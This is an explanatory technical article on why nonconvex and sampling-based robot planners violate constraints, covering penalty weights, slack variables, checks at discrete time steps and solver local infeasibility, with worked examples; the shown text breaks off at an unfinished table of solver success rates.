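# Constraint violations by approximate nonconvex and sampling-based planners

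## Planning under constraints, and what counts as a violation

A planner is an algorithm that searches for a sequence of actions, using a model of what those actions will cause. Self-parking cars, autonomous ships and walking robots use planners to reach a goal while respecting constraints, such as avoiding obstacles, staying within the motors' limits and not falling over. The search is usually too hard to solve exactly in the time available when there are obstacles, so the planner returns an approximate answer, which can violate a constraint.

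Some proposed AI systems face the same difficulty. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued for systems that would choose their actions by planning and would rely on guardrail costs for safety. Designers fix these costs in advance to rule out harmful plans, whatever the task. They give protection only if the planner finds plans that keep the costs low and plans that look harmless in the model are also harmless in the world.

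### The problem in symbols

Write x_k for the state at step k (for a car, its position, heading and speed) and u_k for the action at that step. A planner that looks N steps ahead from the present state x_0 faces this problem:

```
choose      u_0, u_1, …, u_(N-1)
to minimise ℓ(x_0, u_0) + … + ℓ(x_(N-1), u_(N-1)) + ℓ_f(x_N)
subject to  x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k)
            c(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0          at every step k
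```

The function ℓ penalizes each step, for instance for time, effort or distance from the goal, and ℓ_f penalizes the final state. The model f gives the next state from the current state and action, so a starting state and a list of actions determine a whole predicted path, called the rollout. The function c represents the constraints. It is negative where there is room to spare, zero on the boundary and positive where the plan breaks a constraint. If there are several constraints, c has several components, and every one must be zero or less. A plan is feasible if its rollout satisfies this condition throughout, and the feasible set is the set of all such plans.

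Planning for all future time would be ideal, but it is intractable, as Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025) point out in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. The usual alternative is model predictive control (MPC), in which the robot plans over a short horizon, carries out the first action, measures where it has ended up, and plans again. The length of the horizon depends on the machine. Vu and Nguyen (2026), in *Safe-Ballbot*, plan 2.5 seconds ahead for a robot that balances on a ball, and replan ten times a second. Lee (2026), in *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions*, plans ten minutes ahead for a simulated 320-metre tanker, which turns very slowly, and still replans every second. Replanning corrects many small errors, but it also means that every solve has a deadline.

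### Two ways past a round obstacle

As an example, a point robot starts at (0, 0) and must reach (4, 0) in two moves, with all distances in metres. A round obstacle of radius 1, centred at (2, 0), blocks the straight path. A round robot can also be treated as a point if the obstacle is enlarged by the robot's radius, a common method described in *MPC-based motion planning for non-holonomic systems in non-convex domains* (2025). Each action is a displacement, so the model is x_(k+1) = x_k + u_k. The constraint function is c(x) = 1 − d(x), where d(x) is the distance from x to the obstacle's centre, and the cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two moves.

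The robot can pass on the left, with the actions (2, 1.5) and (2, −1.5). At the halfway point it is 1.5 m from the obstacle's centre, and on the straight lines either side of that point it comes no closer than 1.2 m. The mirror image of this plan passes on the right and is just as safe. Averaging the two plans action by action gives (2, 0) twice, which takes the robot through the middle of the obstacle, with c = 1 at the halfway point. The averaged plan also has a lower value of the objective being minimised, 8 against 12.5 for either safe plan.

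A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The feasible set here is not convex, because the point halfway between two feasible plans is infeasible, so the problem is nonconvex. In a convex problem, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan. When the robot has to choose a side, such a plan may not be the best, because no gradual adjustment turns the left-hand plan into the right-hand one without passing through plans that hit the obstacle.

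With M obstacles there are 2^M combinations of sides on which to pass them. Lee timed a planner that solves a separate problem for each combination, and with five obstacles the 32 problems took 16 milliseconds when solved one after another. At that rate, twenty obstacles would produce over a million problems and take almost nine minutes, when the plan is due within a second. Even then, nobody could certify the best plan found as the global optimum, because Lee's planner runs only one iteration of a local method on each combination. *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) describes an exact method, in which integer variables assign each piece of the path to an obstacle-free convex region. But that problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time to find a global solution grows faster than any power of the problem's size, which restricts the method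 to small instances.

Planners in everyday use therefore approximate, in one of two ways. Gradient-based solvers improve an initial guess step by step, using derivatives of the cost, the model and the constraints. They work well where those functions are smooth, but *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) notes that they typically stay on the side of an obstacle where the guess began. Sampling planners draw many random action sequences, run each through the model and build a plan from those with low cost. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) does this by taking a weighted average, and the cross-entropy method by refitting the sampling distribution. Sampling planners need no derivatives, so they can handle abrupt events such as a foot striking the ground. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (Lei, Nešić and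 Pu, 2026) adds that the rollouts are independent and run efficiently in parallel on graphics processors.

### Four events behind the word "failure"

If a planner "fails" in 5% of trials, any of four things may have happened. The solver may have reported failure, leaving the robot without a new plan. The solver may have returned a plan that breaks a constraint in the model's rollout (a predicted violation). The plan may have been feasible in the model, but the world behaved differently (a mismatch). Or the robot may have broken the constraint in the world, or in the simulator used in its place (a realised violation). Only a realised violation does damage, and it is less closely tied to the other three events than one might expect.

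A solver's report of failure is weak evidence even about the problem it was solving. *Real-Time QP Solvers* (Dinh, 2025) tested fourteen solvers on quadratic programs, the convex problems that many robot controllers solve at each step. One solver, at its default settings, reported a problem as infeasible after a single iteration, although a two-line argument shows that the problem is feasible. A correct report can also come too late to be useful. *ElastiQP* (2026) found that the solver ProxQP could take 93 milliseconds or more to report that a problem was infeasible, in a control loop with a time limit of 1 millisecond.

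What happens next depends on the fallback, the action the robot takes when it has no acceptable new plan. Suppose the point robot has made its first move to the left and the solver then crashes. The robot can still carry out the second half of its old plan, (2, −1.5), and it reaches the goal without touching anything. The solver has failed, but there is no violation of any kind. Benders and colleagues make this idea a design requirement called recursive feasibility. If a feasible plan exists now, one must also exist at the next step, and the designer must be able to construct it from the old plan without solving anything. They prove the property under stated assumptions, and warn that moving obstacles can make it fail because the old plan may not satisfy the new constraints.

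Robots respond differently when the solver fails, so the same failure can be harmless on one and dangerous on another. Vu and Nguyen's robot keeps its previous plan when the solver does not converge, as does the rod-and-cable robot in *An Open-Source, Reproducible Tensegrity Robot that can Navigate Among Obstacles* (2025). Lee's tanker holds its rudder angle and speed. Lee and colleagues have no fallback and apply the action from the solver's last attempt, whether or not it is acceptable. A baseline controller in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) passes the original command through unchanged when its safety problem has no solution. In effect, it ignores the obstacles when they crowd the robot most, and it produced significant violations.

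Predicted violations are no better as a guide to collisions. Vu and Nguyen ran their simulated ball-balancing robot through 30 random scenes, each with two discs that turned and changed speed unpredictably. Their constraint limits how fast a plan may approach an obstacle, and a slack variable lets the plan break it for a large penalty. They compared three planners. The first receives the discs' true future positions, the second assumes the discs move at constant velocity, and the third also assumes constant velocity but enlarges each disc's radius by enough to cover 90% of past prediction errors.

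| Forecast of the obstacles | Replans that broke the constraint in the model (of 7,200) | Runs with a collision (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| True future positions | 0 | 0 |
| Constant velocity | 392 | 7 |
| Constant velocity, enlarged obstacles | 329 | 0 |

The two planners without foreknowledge each predicted a constraint violation in roughly one replan in twenty, yet one collided in almost a quarter of its runs and the other never did. The planner that never collided used enlarged obstacles, with an added radius that reaches 61 cm at the end of the horizon, so its predicted violations mostly used up spare distance. Its thirty runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in ten, and it did collide once, by 3.7 cm, in a separate 90-second run among three discs. Vu and Nguyen also report that without the slack variable, the solver would have failed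 at the replans where it predicted a violation. Whether a conflict between constraints appears as a predicted violation or as a solver failure therefore depends on how the designer formulated the problem.

The seven collisions happened when a disc turned towards the planned path, contrary to the constant-velocity forecast. This is a mismatch, and the point robot can have one too if its wheels slip and it completes only part of its sideways movement. With the same solver and plan, if the robot loses a fifth of that movement, the first move ends at (2, 1.2) and the robot clears the obstacle by 3 cm, provided the second move ends at the goal. If it loses two fifths, the first move ends at (2, 0.9), inside the obstacle.

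Shi (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors*, measured this for parking. Shi took 219 manoeuvres, all of them feasible in the model with a buffer of 2 cm around the obstacles, and had a controller follow them in simulation. When the simulated car matched the model, none hit anything. Shi then introduced one discrepancy at a time:

- a 50-millisecond delay in the actuators caused collisions in 1 of the 219 cases;
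- a wheelbase 5% longer than the model's, in 8;
- steering that lagged by 0.2 seconds, in 18;
- actuator limits 20% below those the planner assumed, in 32.

None of these collisions involved a solver failure or a predicted violation. The car's front corners are 3.88 m from its rear axle, so a heading error of 0.3° moves them by 2 cm, the full width of the original buffer. With a 10 cm buffer, collisions caused by lagging steering fell from 18 to 7, but those caused by weak actuators fell only from 32 to 28, because extra distance does not help a car that cannot make the turn. Planning with 90% of the assumed limits and the original buffer reduced the collisions caused by weak actuators from 32 to 12.

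The same effect appears in experiments with a real wheeled robot. *Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares controllers that include the robot's dynamics in the model with controllers that leave them out. Those without the dynamics did slightly worse at low speed and much worse at high speed, with violations of more than 8 cm. However, a model mismatch does not always cause violations. Vu and Nguyen changed their robot's mass by 20% in either direction, and then the height of its centre of gravity, without updating the planner's model. The clearance shrank to 6 cm at worst, and there was no collision.

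Even a realised violation is defined differently across studies. Lee counts one whenever the tanker enters a safety zone around another ship, with a combined safety radius of about a kilometre. The planner that tries every combination of sides did this in 14 of 300 trials, to a median depth of 44 m, which is far from a collision between hulls. Vu and Nguyen count a violation only when the robot's footprint overlaps the obstacle itself, so the two studies' violation rates can't be compared directly.

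Overall success rates obscure even more because they combine collisions with other kinds of failure. *STITCHER* (2025) compares several planners and counts "no path found" separately from collisions. In the narrow corridors of one test building, the planner FASTER failed to return a solution much more often, while GCOPTER collided much more often. Lee and colleagues count a run as successful only if the vehicle arrives in time without a collision, so a vehicle that stops permanently in front of a blocked gap counts as a failure, just like one that crashes. In prepared scenes, several of their planners stopped this way until the 150-second limit ran out, without breaking any constraint.

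## How a constraint is written: penalties, slack variables and checks at time steps

A planner can violate a constraint even when its optimiser is perfect, because several common ways of writing a constraint produce problems whose best solution violates it.

For example, suppose a robot drives x metres along a line, with its goal at 2 metres and a wall at 1 metre. The planning problem is to choose x to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The correct answer is x = 1.

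### One problem written five ways

A hard constraint keeps x ≤ 1 as a separate condition. A value above 1 does not count as a solution, however low its cost, so a perfect optimiser returns x = 1.

A penalty drops the condition and adds a charge for breaking it to the cost. With a quadratic penalty the charge is a weight w times the square of the violation, and the optimiser minimises

```
(x − 2)² + w · max(0, x − 1)²
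```

Beyond the wall, the derivative is 2(x − 2) + 2w(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1 + 1/(1 + w). The violation is therefore 1/(1 + w), which shrinks as the weight w grows but never reaches zero.

An absolute-value penalty, usually written l1, charges for the violation itself:

```
(x − 2)² + w · max(0, x − 1)
```

The derivative beyond the wall is now 2(x − 2) + w, so the minimum is at x = 2 − w/2 as long as that point is past the wall. The violation is 1 − w/2 for weights below 2 and zero for weights of 2 or more.

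| Weight w | Violation, quadratic penalty | Violation, l1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 cm | 75 cm |
| 1 | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| 2 | 33 cm | 0 |
| 9 | 10 cm | 0 |
| 99 | 1 cm | 0 |

The difference comes from the slopes at the wall. Driving a tiny distance δ past the wall lowers the original objective by about 2δ. The l1 penalty adds wδ, so any weight of 2 or more cancels the gain. The quadratic penalty adds only wδ², which is smaller than 2δ for small enough δ. Even at a weight of 1,000, driving less than about 2 mm past the wall still lowers the penalized objective.

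A penalty can also be written with a slack variable. The optimiser minimises (x − 2)² + w·s subject to x ≤ 1 + s and s ≥ 0, where s is the amount by which the plan may break the constraint. At the optimum s equals the violation, so the solutions match those of the l1 penalty. Replacing w·s with w·s² reproduces the quadratic penalty. Safety depends on how the slack is penalised. The slack variable itself helps numerically, because the l1 penalty has a kink at the wall, where its derivative jumps, and the extra variable replaces the kink with smooth constraints that gradient-based solvers can handle.

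Sampling planners can also reject plans that violate the constraint. Suppose the planner draws 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, discards everything above 1, and keeps whichever remaining plan scores best on its objective, here 0.9. The plan it carries out will always pass the check, provided it picks one of the remaining plans instead of averaging them. But if the draws are 1.2, 1.3 and 1.8, it discards all of them and has no plan to carry out.

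### When a penalty is exact

The threshold of 2 in the example is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the lowest achievable cost falls as the constraint loosens. If the wall moves back to 1 + b, the lowest cost becomes (1 − b)², which falls at a rate of 2 per metre at b = 0. A penalty is exact if minimising the penalised cost gives the same solutions as the problem with the hard constraint. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces exact penalties to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967.

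For convex problems, Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state that the penalised problem has the same optimal cost as the hard one if the l1 weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier. If the weight is strictly larger, the two problems also have the same minimisers. Both results require standard conditions, including the existence of a multiplier. The case of equality matters when the cost is linear. Minimising −x subject to x ≤ 1 has a multiplier of 1, and with a weight of exactly 1 the penalised cost is −1 at every x from 1 upwards, so even a perfect optimiser could return x = 50. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) states its version for control problems in one direction only. If the weight is at least as large as the multiplier, every solution of the hard problem also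 solves the penalised one, but a solution of the penalised problem need not solve the hard one.

To use the result, a designer has to know the multiplier before the robot starts, but the multiplier changes with the situation. The weight has to be larger when there is more to gain by violating the constraint. If the robot's goal is at a instead of 2, the multiplier is 2(a − 1). For a goal at 2 m the multiplier is 2, so a weight of 3 is exact. For a goal at 5 m the multiplier is 8, and with the same weight the robot drives 2.5 m past the wall.

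*Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) gives a condition on the penalty weight for MPC. As *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (Paulson, Buehler and colleagues, 2015) restates it, the weight must exceed the largest multiplier over all states from which the hard-constrained problem has a solution. Paulson and colleagues add that this multiplier is hard to compute, because the set of such states often has no explicit description and the search is nonconvex even when the control problem is convex. For simpler controllers, solving a finite number of linear programs gives a conservative bound. Otherwise, Jerez and colleagues note, engineers treat the weight as a tuning parameter, so nobody has shown that it is large enough.

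The result is weaker still for nonconvex problems. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (Elango, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under a regularity condition, each strict local minimum of the hard-constrained problem is also a local minimum of the penalised one once the weight is large enough. The paper's solver converges to a stationary point of the penalised cost, where no small change lowers the cost to first order. If that point is feasible, it is also a KKT point of the hard-constrained problem, but the theorem does not rule out convergence to an infeasible point. Nor does any choice of weight ensure that a solver finds the best of several minima.

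### Why engineers soften constraints anyway

A solver with a hard constraint returns no action when no plan satisfies the constraint. If a gust pushes the robot past the limit to x = 1.05, every plan starts in violation, and the solver can only report failure just when the robot most needs to reverse. With a penalty or a slack variable, the problem always has a solution, and here it is a good one that moves the robot back.

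Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, distinguish constraints that can stay hard from those that cannot. The controller chooses the inputs, so it can always respect the actuators' physical limits, but disturbances can push the state past its limits. One alternative to softening the state constraints is to delete them from part of the horizon until a solution exists, but Zeilinger and colleagues warn that this can produce large violations that the designer cannot tune.

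Softening can also invalidate the usual proof that an MPC controller is stable, which shows that the optimal cost falls at every step. The proof fails if the designer also softens the terminal constraint, which requires the plan to end in a region from which a simple controller can take over. The plan may then end where no such controller is available, and even where one is, the slack penalties can make the total cost rise. Zeilinger and colleagues recover the guarantee for linear systems by limiting how far the terminal constraint can be softened.

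Some systems face disturbances with no upper bound, such as Gaussian noise, which will eventually push the state out of any bounded region and so make violations certain. To handle such disturbances, Paulson and colleagues soften the constraints with an l1 penalty on slack and also plan with a margin. They tested their controller on a simulated fermentation process in which high acid concentrations can switch the cells out of their fuel-producing stage. Over 100 runs it never violated the acid limits, while a standard MPC controller did so in about 20% of runs.

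The margin accounts for much of that result. Paulson and colleagues allowed a violation probability of 10%, but enforced it with an inequality that holds for any distribution with a given variance. At 10%, the inequality requires a margin of three standard deviations, which for Gaussian errors corresponds to a violation probability of about 0.1%. A soft constraint with a large margin can therefore be safer in practice than a hard constraint without a margin.

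The choice of penalty is more questionable than the decision to soften the constraint. *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) describes replacing state constraints with penalties, often quadratic ones, as common practice. In the wall example, a quadratic penalty leaves a violation at every finite weight. A margin can offset this violation. With w = 9, moving the wall 11 cm closer to the robot in the planner's problem makes the robot stop at the real wall. But the margin needed is the multiplier divided by 2w, so the designer again has to know the multiplier.

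### What very large weights do to a solver

Making the weight very large reduces the violation in theory, but it slows down gradient-based solvers. Suppose the wall problem also has an unconstrained variable y with cost y². Past the wall, the quadratic penalty gives the total cost a curvature of 2 + 2w in the x direction, while the curvature in y stays at 2. Plain gradient descent is unstable unless its step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. At w = 9 that limit is 0.1, and the error in y halves about every three steps. At w = 999 the limit is 0.001, and halving the error takes about 350 steps.

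*Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* gives this ill-conditioning as a drawback of penalty methods. More sophisticated solvers have a related problem. Elango and colleagues warn that with a very large l1 weight, their method can make vanishingly small progress while still far from a solution. They raise the weight gradually, by factors of ten, and rescale the variables and constraints to similar magnitudes. Paulson and colleagues add that at some weight, changes in the original cost become too small for the solver to detect next to the penalty. The robot would then avoid the wall, but nothing would drive it toward the goal. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* describes the same dilemma, in which a small linear term can lose exactness and a large one can be detrimental.

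An augmented Lagrangian avoids much of the difficulty by estimating the multiplier during the solve. It adds a linear term μ(x − 1) to the quadratic penalty, where μ is the current estimate, and raises μ after each round in proportion to the remaining violation. In the wall problem with w fixed at 9, the first round uses μ = 0 and leaves a violation of 10 cm. The second uses μ = 1.8 and leaves 1 cm, and the third uses μ = 1.98 and leaves 1 mm.

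*A software framework for embedded nonlinear model predictive control* (2018) presents GRAMPC, a solver that works this way and also adapts the penalty weights. GRAMPC caps both the multipliers and the weights to prevent unlimited growth and numerical instability. If a cap is below the true multiplier, the violation returns. In the example, if μ could not exceed 1, the robot would settle 5 cm past the wall no matter how many rounds the solver ran.

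### Weights that adapt while the robot moves

Two recent sampling planners, both built on MPPI, choose the penalty weight again at each control step. *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that a robot repeats, such as laps of a track. Its planner draws many penalty weights at random, computes an MPPI plan for each from one shared set of rollouts, and checks which plans are feasible in the model. It carries out the first action of the feasible plan with the lowest objective value. If no plan is feasible, it uses the one with the smallest total violation.

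In simulated racing, the car lapped slowly with a fixed high weight and ran off the track with a fixed low one. The adaptive planner kept it on the track through all 150 laps of learning. Zang and colleagues then ran the planner on a real one-fifth-scale car, outdoors on grass, using a vehicle model they knew was inaccurate. Average speed rose by 75%, to 3.5 m/s, and the best lap was 31.43% faster than the best lap of an earlier method, which kept crashing.

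The earlier method uses the cross-entropy method instead of MPPI, so it differs in more than its weight. The simulated comparison with fixed weights is therefore better evidence for adaptation than the lap record. Each controller had only five runs, too few to reveal rare crashes. The feasibility check also relies on the model, so it can't catch a plan that is safe only in the rollout.

In *DM-MPPI*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule. Their planner tracks the share of sampled trajectories that violate a constraint, raises the weight when a running average of that share exceeds a target, and lowers it when the average falls below. This signal is indirect because the robot carries out a weighted average of the samples, not a typical sample. On two simulated tracks, the full planner averaged 0.8 and 1.0 boundary violations, against 0.7 and 1.3 for ordinary MPPI with the same 500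 samples. Ordinary MPPI therefore did slightly better on the first track, although Li and colleagues say their planner had the fewest violations on both. With eight random seeds and spreads of 0.3 to 0.6, the differences are too small to show which planner is better on either track. The full planner also changes the temperature, the noise and the target speed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive weight.

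### Violations between time steps

A planner enforces even a hard constraint only at the times when it checks it. If a robot moves at 5 m/s and the planner checks for collisions every 0.1 seconds, the checked points are 0.5 m apart. An obstacle 0.4 m wide can fit between two of them, so the planned path can go straight through the obstacle and still pass every check.

This would happen on one crossing in five if the checked points fell at random along the path, but an optimiser does not place them at random. Where passing through the obstacle gives a lower objective value than going round it, a small change of speed that puts the obstacle between two checks lowers the objective, and the search will tend to find it.

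The point robot that has to pass a round obstacle in two moves shows the same effect. If the planner checks only the halfway point, the lowest-cost plan that passes this check puts the point at (2, 1), on the obstacle's edge, and has a cost of 10. The robot cuts 11 cm into the obstacle on the way there. A plan whose whole path stays clear must go through (2, 1.155) or further out, and has a cost of at least 10.67. A perfect optimiser returns the colliding plan because its cost is lower.

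Elango and colleagues measured this by comparing their method with one that checks constraints only at the time steps. In a problem with static obstacles, the objective being minimized was 5.06 for the plan checked only at the steps and 47.91 for the plan that respected the constraints throughout. In the first plan, acceleration fell below its required minimum between checks. In a rocket landing, the corresponding values were 170.1 kg and 180.5 kg, and the plan checked only at the steps broke limits on thrust and tilt. With moving obstacles, checking only at the steps produced no physically meaningful plan on the same time grid.

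The simplest remedy is to check more often. Checking every 0.02 seconds puts the points at most 10 cm apart, but with 20 obstacles and a horizon of 2.5 seconds it raises the number of obstacle constraints from 500 to 2,500. Enlarging the obstacles instead takes less computation. If the path between checks is straight and the points are 0.5 m apart, a round obstacle of radius 1 m needs only 3 cm of extra radius. One of radius 20 cm needs 12 cm, which can close a narrow gap.

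Continuous-time constraint satisfaction, the approach of Elango and colleagues, replaces the separate checks with a total for each interval between steps. The planner adds up the squared violation over the interval and requires the total to be zero. Since a square is never negative, the total can be zero only if the plan respects the constraint throughout the interval, apart from isolated instants.

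In practice the solver must allow a small positive total, ε, because a squared violation has zero slope at the boundary and an l1 penalty on it would no longer be exact. Driving at 5 m/s through the middle of the 0.4 m obstacle gives a total of about 0.0011 in metres and seconds, so ε = 0.0001 rules it out, but the robot could still drive through an obstacle 18 cm wide. The largest violation at any instant shrinks only with the cube root of ε, so reducing it tenfold takes an ε a thousand times smaller. Elango and colleagues report that with well-scaled constraints, an ε near 0.0001 kept violations within 1%. They also derive a margin that removes the remaining violation of inequality constraints. Their compiled solver took 42.5 milliseconds on average for the rocket landing and 59.4 milliseconds for obstacle avoidance. A robot at 5 m/s travels 30 cm in the time the obstacle avoidance solve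 takes.

Semi-infinite programming treats the constraint as an infinite number of conditions on a finite number of decision variables. The solver starts with a few of the conditions, finds the point where the resulting plan violates the constraint most, adds the condition for that point and solves again. It can search over time as well as over points on the robot's body. Each round then also requires a search for the worst instant, and the plan may violate the constraint at an instant that this search misses.

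The wheeled robot in *Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* replans 20 times a second with such a method. Its planner searches the continuous shape of the robot and a continuous range of position errors, but checks for collisions only at discrete times, though on a finer time grid than planners typically use.

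## Local optima and solvers that stop at infeasible points

Real solvers can fail even when the constraints are written correctly. On a nonconvex problem, a gradient-based solver may stop at a safe but suboptimal plan, or at one that violates a constraint even though a safe plan exists.

### How gradient-based solvers proceed

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) replaces a hard problem with a series of easier ones. Joshy and Hwang (2025), in *OpenSQP*, describe the iteration, which their own solver OpenSQP and the commercial solver SNOPT both follow:

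1. Linearise. At the current guess, the solver replaces the constraints with straight-line approximations and the objective with a quadratic one.
2. Solve. The resulting quadratic program gives a direction to move in.
3. Test. The solver picks a step length along that direction that sufficiently lowers a merit function, which combines the objective with the constraint violation.
4. Repeat, until the point meets the solver's conditions for a solution within a tolerance.

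Interior-point solvers add a barrier instead. *On the Implementation of an Interior-Point Filter Line-Search Algorithm* (Wächter and Biegler, 2004) describes IPOPT, the best known of these solvers. IPOPT turns each constraint c(x) ≤ 0 into an equation c(x) + s = 0 with a slack s that must stay positive, and adds −μ ln(s) to the objective, which grows without limit as s approaches zero. For the robot with a target at 2 m and a wall at 1 m, the minimum lies 37 cm short of the wall at μ = 1, 5 cm short at μ = 0.1 and 5 mm short at μ = 0.01. IPOPT solves the problem approximately for one value of μ, then lowers μ and continues from that solution.

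Within each round, IPOPT linearises the equations, computes a step and shortens it so that every slack stays positive. It accepts the new point if either the violation or the barrier objective falls enough. It also keeps a filter, a record of combinations of violation and objective that it will not return to. If the point fails either test, IPOPT halves the step and tries again.

Despite their name, interior-point solvers can pass through plans that violate constraints. The slacks s stay positive throughout, but the equation c(x) + s = 0 may hold only once the solver converges. If a time limit stops the solver early, the plan it returns may be infeasible.

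### KKT points and local infeasibility

Most solvers aim for a KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. For an objective f and one constraint c, it satisfies

```
c(x) ≤ 0,    λ ≥ 0,    λ · c(x) = 0,    ∇f(x) + λ ∇c(x) = 0
```

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The point is feasible, and any small change that lowers the objective to first order would break the constraint. At the wall, the objective has slope −2 and the constraint has slope 1, so x = 1 is a KKT point with λ = 2.

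A KKT point can be far from the best plan. Suppose the point robot travels from (0, 0) to (4, 0) in two moves, but the round obstacle is half a metre further left, at (2, 0.5). If the planner checks the whole path, the lowest objective value is 8.6 for plans that pass on the right and 15.0 for plans that pass on the left. A solver that starts on the left will usually return the left-hand plan, which avoids the obstacle but uses more effort than necessary.

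A KKT point need not be a local optimum. If the planner checks only the halfway point, then (2, 1.5), on the far edge of the obstacle, is a KKT point, but moving the halfway point along the edge in either direction lowers the cost. Joshy and Hwang give the extra curvature conditions that guarantee a local optimum.

Local infeasibility is more dangerous than a local optimum. The plan breaks a constraint and no small change reduces the violation, so the solver has no direction to follow, even though feasible plans may exist further away.

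### A robot on the wrong side of a pillar

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor with a pillar in the middle. Let x be its sideways position as it passes the pillar, with positive values to the right, and let the constraint be

```
c(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x − 0.1 ≤ 0
```

The left gap is wide enough, and every x from about −1.30 to −0.67 is feasible, with c = −0.4 at x = −1. The right gap is too narrow, and the smallest violation there is c = 0.19, near x = 0.96. Between the gaps, c rises to 0.91 near x = 0.075, where the robot would drive into the pillar.

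The robot is already on the right, so the objective is (x − 1.5)² and the solver starts at x = 1.5. The table shows the progress of an SQP solver that accepts a step only if the violation falls, and otherwise halves the step.

| Current x | c(x) | Slope of c | Step from the linearised problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1.91 | 7.80 | −0.25 | Full step accepted |
| 1.25 | 0.61 | 3.18 | −0.19 | Full step accepted |
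| 1.06 | 0.24 | 0.86 | −0.27 | Violation would rise to 0.28, so half the step |
| 0.93 | 0.20 | −0.22 | +0.90 | Violation would rise to 5.9, so a sixteenth of the step |

The steps then shrink and the solver settles near x = 0.96. The slope of c is zero there, so the linearised constraint becomes 0.19 + 0 · p ≤ 0, which no step p can satisfy. Plain descent on the violation ends at the same place from every start to the right of about 0.075 and reaches the safe gap from every start to the left. Solvers that take long steps can jump over the peak, so the dividing line is less sharp for them.

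Joshy and Hwang point out that linearised constraints can contradict each other even when the original problem is feasible. When this happens, SNOPT penalises violations instead of forbidding them. OpenSQP adds a variable that can relax each violated constraint until the step only has to avoid increasing the violation, to first order. A zero step always meets that condition, so the solver always has a valid next step, but at x = 0.96 that step makes no progress.

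A soft constraint can hide infeasibility. With an l1 penalty of weight 100, the solver converges to a local minimum near x = 0.962 and reports success, although the plan violates the constraint by 0.19. The violation occurs because the solver found the wrong minimum. The weight is large enough, because the multiplier at the true solution is about 2.4 and the penalty is therefore exact there.

### What IPOPT's restoration phase can establish

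If IPOPT shortens a step below a minimum length without finding an acceptable point, it enters a restoration phase, in which it sets aside the original objective and tries to reduce the constraint violation. If it finds a point that passes the filter, it returns to the original problem. Otherwise it may converge to a point where the violation stops falling and print "Converged to a point of local infeasibility. Problem may be infeasible."

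COIN-OR, the open-source project that hosts IPOPT, explains in the solver's documentation that the returned point locally minimises the sum of the violations. It suggests using that point to find the constraint responsible, and trying another starting point if the user believes the problem is feasible. In the corridor, the message would be correct at x = 0.96 even though the left gap is open. Such a result does not show whether a nonconvex problem has a feasible plan further away. In a convex problem it would prove that no feasible plan exists, because a local minimum of the violation would also be the global one.

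IPOPT's message "Restoration Failed!" is even weaker evidence that a problem is infeasible. It means that the restoration phase found no acceptable point, which can happen because the user's code supplies wrong derivatives. Some infeasible problems also have no point of local infeasibility where a solver could stop. *A derivative-free approach to optimal control problems* (Bouchet, Audet and Bourdin, 2021) gives the example of the constraint e^x ≤ 0, whose violation keeps falling as x decreases but never reaches zero.

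The restoration phase also guards against convergence to a point that is neither feasible nor stationary for the constraint violation, meaning that a small move from the point would reduce the violation. Wächter and Biegler (2000), in *Failure of global convergence for a class of interior point methods*, used a simple, well-posed example to show that some interior-point methods can converge to such a point.

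A problem with one variable and two constraints shows how this kind of trap works. The constraints are x² ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0.5, which every x ≥ 1 satisfies, and the method starts at x = −2 with both slacks equal to 1. A full step must satisfy both linearised constraints, but keeping the slack of x² ≥ 1 positive requires a step shorter than 0.75, and keeping the slack of x ≥ 0.5 positive requires one longer than 2.5. The method therefore has to shorten the step, and the same conflict returns at every later iteration. Keeping the slack of x² ≥ 1 positive also limits each rightward move to less than half the distance to zero, so x stays negative however long the method runs and never reaches the feasible points, which are all positive.

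A solver with a restoration phase would stop taking these ever-shorter steps and reduce the violation directly. In this example, plain descent on the total violation would stop at x = −1, where x² ≥ 1 just holds and x ≥ 0.5 fails by 1.5. That point is locally infeasible, so a report of local infeasibility would be accurate, but the robot would still have no safe plan. Benson, Shanno and Vanderbei (2000), in *Interior-Point Methods for Nonconvex Nonlinear Programming*, derive three other remedies for Wächter and Biegler's example: shifting the slacks, limiting the step with a trust region, and modifying the barrier.

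### How often solvers succeed

Joshy and Hwang ran five solvers on 575 problems from CUTEst, a standard collection of optimisation problems. Each problem had at most 100 variables and 100 constraints, and each solver had at most 250 iterations. A run counted as a success if the solver itself reported one.

Unbounded and infeasible problems counted as failures for every solver. The set also included 43 overdetermined problems, which have more equality constraints than variables. IPOPT, SLSQP and trust-constr failed on all 43, while SNOPT and OpenSQP solved about a fifth of them. The last column below excludes these problems.

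| Solver | Type | Success on all 575 | Success without the 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
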